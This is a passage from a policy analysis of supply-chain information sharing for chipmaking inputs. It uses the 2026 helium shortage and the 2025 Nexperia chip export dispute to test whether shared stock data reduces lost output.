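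Any group small enough to trust its members will also leave out countries it needs. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) argued that Pax Silica had chosen members for their technology and money while still depending on mineral producers outside the group. Some producers, such as Kazakhstan and Argentina, have since joined. China has not, and *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle". Chinese companies are unlikely to volunteer data to Pax Silica.

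Taiwan is the most serious gap. It makes most of the world's advanced logic chips but has signed neither the Pax Silica declaration nor the Indo-Pacific agreement, and it does not belong to the G7 or the IEA. It issued a joint statement with the United States in January 2026 supporting Pax Silica's principles and attended the June summit as a non-signatory (TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026)), but attending does not put Taiwanese stock figures into a shared system. Letting industry bodies report alongside governments would be a practical way around the diplomatic problem. Taiwan's chipmakers could then submit a combined figure for each gas and metal without Taiwan having to join as a state.

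## Judging whether sharing helped: helium and Nexperia

When a chip plant keeps running through a shortage, a ministry, a gas supplier and the plant's own purchasing manager may all claim the credit. Four questions help to test whether shared information deserves any of it:

1. Did companies or governments know about the weakness beforehand?
2. Did a warning reach someone able to act?
3. Did anyone act differently because of it?
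4. Did factories lose less output than they otherwise would have?

Documents can usually settle whether anyone knew and who received a warning. Showing that the warning changed someone's behaviour takes more care, because a company that signs a new gas contract after a ministry's alert may have been about to sign it anyway. The output saved is the hardest to establish, since half of the calculation describes something that never happened:

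output saved = loss without sharing − actual loss

### Estimating the output saved

A warning that works can look like a false alarm. If officials predict a shortage and companies find other suppliers before any plant stops, critics can say there was never any danger.

The usual solution is to compare plants that had the information with similar plants that did not. This can overstate the benefit if the information only helped some plants buy gas that others would otherwise have got. Suppose both groups would have lost 10 per cent of their output in a gas shortage, but with a reporting scheme, members lose 7 per cent and outsiders lose 13 per cent. The scheme would seem to have saved its members 6 per cent, even though it saved no output overall. An evaluator therefore has to add up the output of both groups.

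Companies that volunteer for a scheme may also be the careful ones, with large stocks and several suppliers, which would bias a comparison with other companies. Comparing countries that introduce a compulsory duty at different times avoids some of this bias, as the research on American and Canadian medicine shortages did. Researchers can also compare inputs within one company, setting those on the government's watch list against those that aren't. They should count output over about a year, because a factory that stops for a week and then works overtime has only delayed its output.

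Nobody has made such a comparison for AI inputs, but two recent supply disruptions, one of helium and one of Nexperia's simple chips, allow a rough answer to each question.

### The helium shortage of 2026

Chipmakers pass helium behind a wafer to cool it during etching. They also use it to find leaks, flush out other gases and carry chemicals into the machines that deposit thin films. TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026) puts helium at less than 1 per cent of the cost of making a wafer, and lists TSMC's CoWoS packaging among the processes most sensitive to losing it. Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar, estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of the machines in a plant use the gas, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026).

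Qatar extracts its helium from natural gas at Ras Laffan, an industrial complex on its coast. Taiwan News reports that Iranian drones hit the complex on 2 March 2026 and ballistic missiles did so on 18 March. The attacks and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut the world's helium supply by about 30 per cent. *Taiwan's chip sector calls for strategic helium stockpiles* (Bruyas, 2026) reports that the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth put the net shortage at only about 15 per cent, because producers had been making more than the market needed before the war.

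*Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) reports that repairs could take three to five years. Qatar restarted part of its production in the second half of the year, but South Korea was still waiting for normal gas shipments in late November, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea asks Qatar to prioritize LNG supplies* (2026).

#### A weakness that grew in plain sight

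Buyers had good reason to worry about Qatar. In *Helium*, the newsletter author realpriceofrisk traces an earlier shortage, from 2018 to 2020, to the 2017 blockade of Qatar by its neighbours. Yet Taiwan's chipmakers increased Qatar's share of their rare gas purchases from 46 per cent to nearly 88 per cent in 2025, making them more exposed than any other major buyer, according to Hsiao.

The effect on days of cover is large. Suppose a plant uses 100 units of helium a day, recovers 60 for reuse and buys the other 40. It holds 2,400 units, enough to replace its purchases for 60 days. The table shows how long that stock lasts if all deliveries from Qatar stop, and how that changes if the plant recovers more of its gas.

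| Share of purchases from Qatar | Recovers 60 units a day | Recovers 75 units a day |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 130 days | 706 days |
| 88% | 68 days | 119 days |

Buying more from Qatar therefore reduced this plant's protection by about two months, and better recycling would restore most of that. Recovery rates of 60 to 75 per cent are realistic for Taiwan, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan and South Korea Safeguard Semiconductor Supply Chains Amid US-Iranian Tensions* (2026). The institute also says that Taiwan's helium supply was more diversified than South Korea's, which is hard to reconcile with the import figures. South Korea bought about 65 per cent of its helium from Qatar. Recycling better explains Taiwan's relative comfort, since more than 70 per cent of its plants recycled helium before the war, while Samsung began only in 2024.

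The U.S. Geological Survey listed helium as critical in 2018 but later removed it because domestic supply looked secure, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). That judgement did not consider helium supply to the plants in Taiwan and South Korea that make most of the chips for American AI companies.

#### What governments asked and did

No government gave chipmakers useful advance notice. South Korea's industry ministry named helium as a risk on 5 March, three days after the first attack, and began checking supply and demand for 14 chip materials and types of equipment that came largely from the Middle East, according to EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Qatar's state gas company had already told its customers that it could not meet its contracts, so the largest buyers had little need for a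 ministry's warning.

The ministry's questions about stocks were more useful than its alert. By the end of March a South Korean official could say that the country had enough helium to last until at least June, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald. A helium supplier told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months' worth. But IntelliNews' *South Korean industry faces crisis over critical material shortages* (2026) reports that most plants keep only about a week's supply on site.

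Both figures can be right. Liquid helium slowly boils away, so companies keep little at the plant, and the Global Taiwan Institute notes that much of the reserve was spread along the supply chain. An agency that recorded only "six months" would have missed how much each plant depended on the next delivery. It needs separate figures for helium at the plant, in the supplier's depot and at sea.

South Korea then set up a task force of 40 officials and allocated a supplementary budget of 869 billion won (about $585 million) for supply chains, partly to cover the extra cost of buying materials outside the Middle East and to build more gas storage. The industry minister said in April that the government had secured American helium through the end of June. TrendForce reports that Samsung and SK Hynix also signed new long-term contracts with the gas companies Linde and Air Products and accepted higher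 prices. Public reports do not show how much of this gas the companies would have found without the ministry.

Taiwan left more of the work to its companies. The economy ministry said in March that supply was stable, that Taiwan recycled most of its helium and that suppliers had alternatives ready, according to Taiwan News. In April the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association said that its members had begun to face shortages by the third week of the war. Both statements can be true, since some companies can run short while the national total is stable. The government had no helium stock of its own, and the association asked it to build one.

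Japan's industry ministry reported in early April that helium stocks would last until early May and that American replacements were on the way. Japan had less to replace because it already bought about 60 per cent of its helium from the United States. Even so, some Japanese dealers limited sales, and one redirected gas from its overseas business to customers at home.

The EU took about 40 per cent of its helium from Qatar, according to interface's *Iran War Chokepoints Begin to Cast Doubt on Global Chip Supply*. The Deep Dive's *Taiwan Chips In Limbo* reports that EU chipmakers saw no immediate threat. There is no public sign that the Chips Act's monitoring system changed what any of them did.

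Exporters outside the Gulf also kept more helium for themselves. Russia restricted helium exports in April. China began moving towards a helium reserve in June and banned exports on 10 July. According to Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, the ban suggested that China did not expect the Middle East to settle down soon. It also showed buyers how a government with better data on Chinese stocks judged the outlook.

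The US Energy Department did not list helium as a critical material until 23 October, nearly eight months after the war began. It will now monitor the gas more closely, which may help in the next shortage.

#### Why the plants kept running

Helium got scarce and expensive, but the chip industry seems to have lost very little output. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reports that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption by the end of July. In November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had still not heard of any company closing a plant (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Small losses may have gone unreported. The Deccan Herald's report says production at some companies in the chip supply chain had started to be affected in March, and no government or industry body has published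 a total for lost output.

Some forecasts were much gloomier. On 9 June, Kara (2026), in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, reported that East Asian plants had almost used up their 60 to 90 days of reserves and predicted that chipmakers would have to ration helium within another 90 days. The forecast made sense if little new gas was arriving. Shipments that had left the Gulf before the war kept plants supplied until early April, so a plant with 60 days of stock that then lost 88 per cent of its purchases would have run out around mid-June.

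Stocks alone cannot explain why the plants were still running weeks later. They lasted long enough for other supplies to arrive, mostly from the United States, which became the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). American exports rose by 70 per cent after the war began. Gas companies also drew on helium stored in underground caverns. Linde had opened one in Texas the year before, with room for more than 3 billion cubic feet.

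Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of the rating agency Moody's mainly credits chipmakers' buying power. Chipmakers can outbid nearly all other users, he told Petroni and Orru in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, and the caverns held more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. Suppliers also customarily serve chipmakers and hospitals first in a shortage, as Kornbluth told Fortune (2026), and chipmakers had both this priority and their buying power before any ministry held a meeting.

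This left less helium for other users. Quinn-Barabanov says that chip companies take about a quarter of the world's helium. If total supply fell by 15 per cent and they still got their usual amount, everyone else would get a fifth less. Krugel estimates the chip industry's share at 10 to 15 per cent, which would make the cut about 17 per cent. The American distributor Airgas halved deliveries to some customers. A researcher in Osaka told Physics Today that Japanese laboratories without equipment to recover their helium increasingly had to shut down instruments.

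Comparing South Korea with Taiwan gives the best available hint about whether government coordination helped. The government led the response in South Korea, companies led it in Taiwan, and neither had broad stoppages. This suggests that government coordination was not decisive, although Taiwan's helium recycling makes the comparison uneven. Comparing Samsung with Intel would be less useful. Intel's plants are largely in the United States, near American helium supplies, so any difference would mostly reflect the effect of depending on Qatari helium.

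Figures from smaller Taiwanese chipmakers would be more revealing than TSMC's, because TSMC could cope alone. It had more than two months of stock and recovered 80 to 90 per cent of its helium at its leading plants. If the industry association published which types of members ran short in March and whether they lost output, the government would know whom a shared reserve or an earlier phone call might have helped.

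The rescue has also left Asian chipmakers heavily dependent on one country again, and that country's gas companies have been drawing down the cavern reserves that eased this shortage. An agency that wants warning of the next shortage should start by asking how full the caverns are.

### The Nexperia dispute

The helium buyers had large reserves and a supplier willing to sell, while carmakers had neither when they lost access to Nexperia's chips in October 2025.

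Nexperia is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company. It makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many of which cost a few cents. A modern car can contain hundreds of them. Nexperia makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but packages about 70 per cent of its European-made chips in China, mainly in Dongguan. A Chinese export ban could therefore cut off a German carmaker's supply of chips even if their wafers were made in Germany.

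| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September | The United States extends its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, including Wingtech's |
| 30 September | The Dutch government takes power to block decisions at Nexperia |
| 4 October | China bans exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations |
| 10 October | Nexperia tells customers that it can no longer guarantee deliveries |
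| 12 October | The Dutch government makes its order public |
| 28 October | Honda stops production at a car plant in Mexico |
| 30 October | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in South Korea |
| Early November | China grants exemptions and some shipments resume |
| 19 November | The Dutch government suspends its order |

#### What carmakers and governments knew

Carmakers had learned from the 2021 shortage that running out of a cheap chip can stop an assembly line. But they buy most of their electronics as finished units from companies such as Bosch, so they often don't know whose diodes are inside or how many their suppliers have left. The European carmakers' association, ACEA, said on 16 October that stocks would last only a few weeks. Other companies make similar chips, but approving them for use in cars would take months.

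Governments had known about the conflict over Nexperia for longer. Dutch court papers show that American officials told the Dutch foreign ministry in June that the company would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape US restrictions. In September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law that no minister had used before, because he feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe.

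The minister could hardly have warned carmakers that he was about to act, because Wingtech might have heard too. But if a regular survey had already been collecting figures on their chip stocks, he could have checked them without revealing his plans. Comparing a few weeks of stock with the months needed to approve a substitute would have shown him how badly Chinese retaliation could hurt. The ministry might then have prepared a plan for deliveries, or asked parts makers to hold more chips well before September.

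Such a stock would have cost very little. If a company builds a million cars a year and each uses 500 of these chips at three cents apiece, or $15 per car, a 60-day stock would cost about $2.5 million. Honda expected the shortage to reduce its production by about 110,000 vehicles and its profits by 150 billion yen, about $1 billion. Even if storage and handling cost several times as much as the chips, the stock would have cost far less than a loss of that size, provided the company knew which chips to buy.

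#### How European monitoring performed

The EU's monitoring system depends on alerts from national authorities, but in the Nexperia case a national government helped set off the disruption and kept its order secret for 12 days. The system issued no public alert before Nexperia wrote to its customers. The Commission joined the talks with China, but it relied on what companies chose to tell it.

In its proposal for a new Chips Act, the European Commission (2026) counts the existing crisis-response mechanism as part of "considerable progress" but admits that Europe's chip production still has large gaps. For ordinary chips like Nexperia's, the mechanism gave governments a place to meet after the damage had started. The planned power to demand information before a crisis would have helped more if officials had used it early enough.

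#### What ended the stoppage

Diplomacy restarted the exports. After the meeting between Trump and Xi, China exempted chips for civilian use from its ban, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. The Dutch suspension came after chips were already moving. Better information about stocks might have reduced the damage in October, but it could not have ended China's ban.

Supply did not return to normal at once. Nexperia's head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October over a payment dispute, and the two halves of the company continued to fight for control. Honda paused production in Japan and China around the New Year, again because it lacked chips. In February 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run.

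Comparing carmakers could show how much preparation helped. Volkswagen and BMW kept their main plants running that autumn, while Honda did not. None of the three has published how many Nexperia chips it and its suppliers held on 4 October, or when it started looking for substitutes. With that information, researchers could begin to separate the value of stocks from the value of knowing early.

### Comparing the two cases

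| Question | Helium, 2026 | Nexperia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the weakness known? | Yes, from trade data and earlier shortages | In part; many carmakers could not see which chips their suppliers used |
| Did a warning reach someone able to act? | Only after the first attack | Only after China's ban |
| Did anyone act differently because of it? | Buyers found new gas, mostly through their own suppliers | Buyers looked for substitutes, but approval took too long |
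| Was less output lost? | Little output lost; no evidence that sharing was the reason | Substantial output lost; no evidence that sharing reduced it |

Nexperia's chips are far simpler than AI accelerators, but similar parts control power in servers, and a missing one can delay an expensive rack just as it can delay a car. AI chips also often cross borders for packaging, so a map that shows only where companies make wafers leaves out a place where supply can stop.

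The remedy is harder to copy for high-bandwidth memory. A company that spends $30 billion a year on this memory would need nearly $5 billion to hold a 60-day stock, and a new generation of accelerators could make that stock obsolete. Few companies will keep that much in reserve, so they have more to gain from warnings that come early enough for them to reserve capacity at a second supplier and test its chips.
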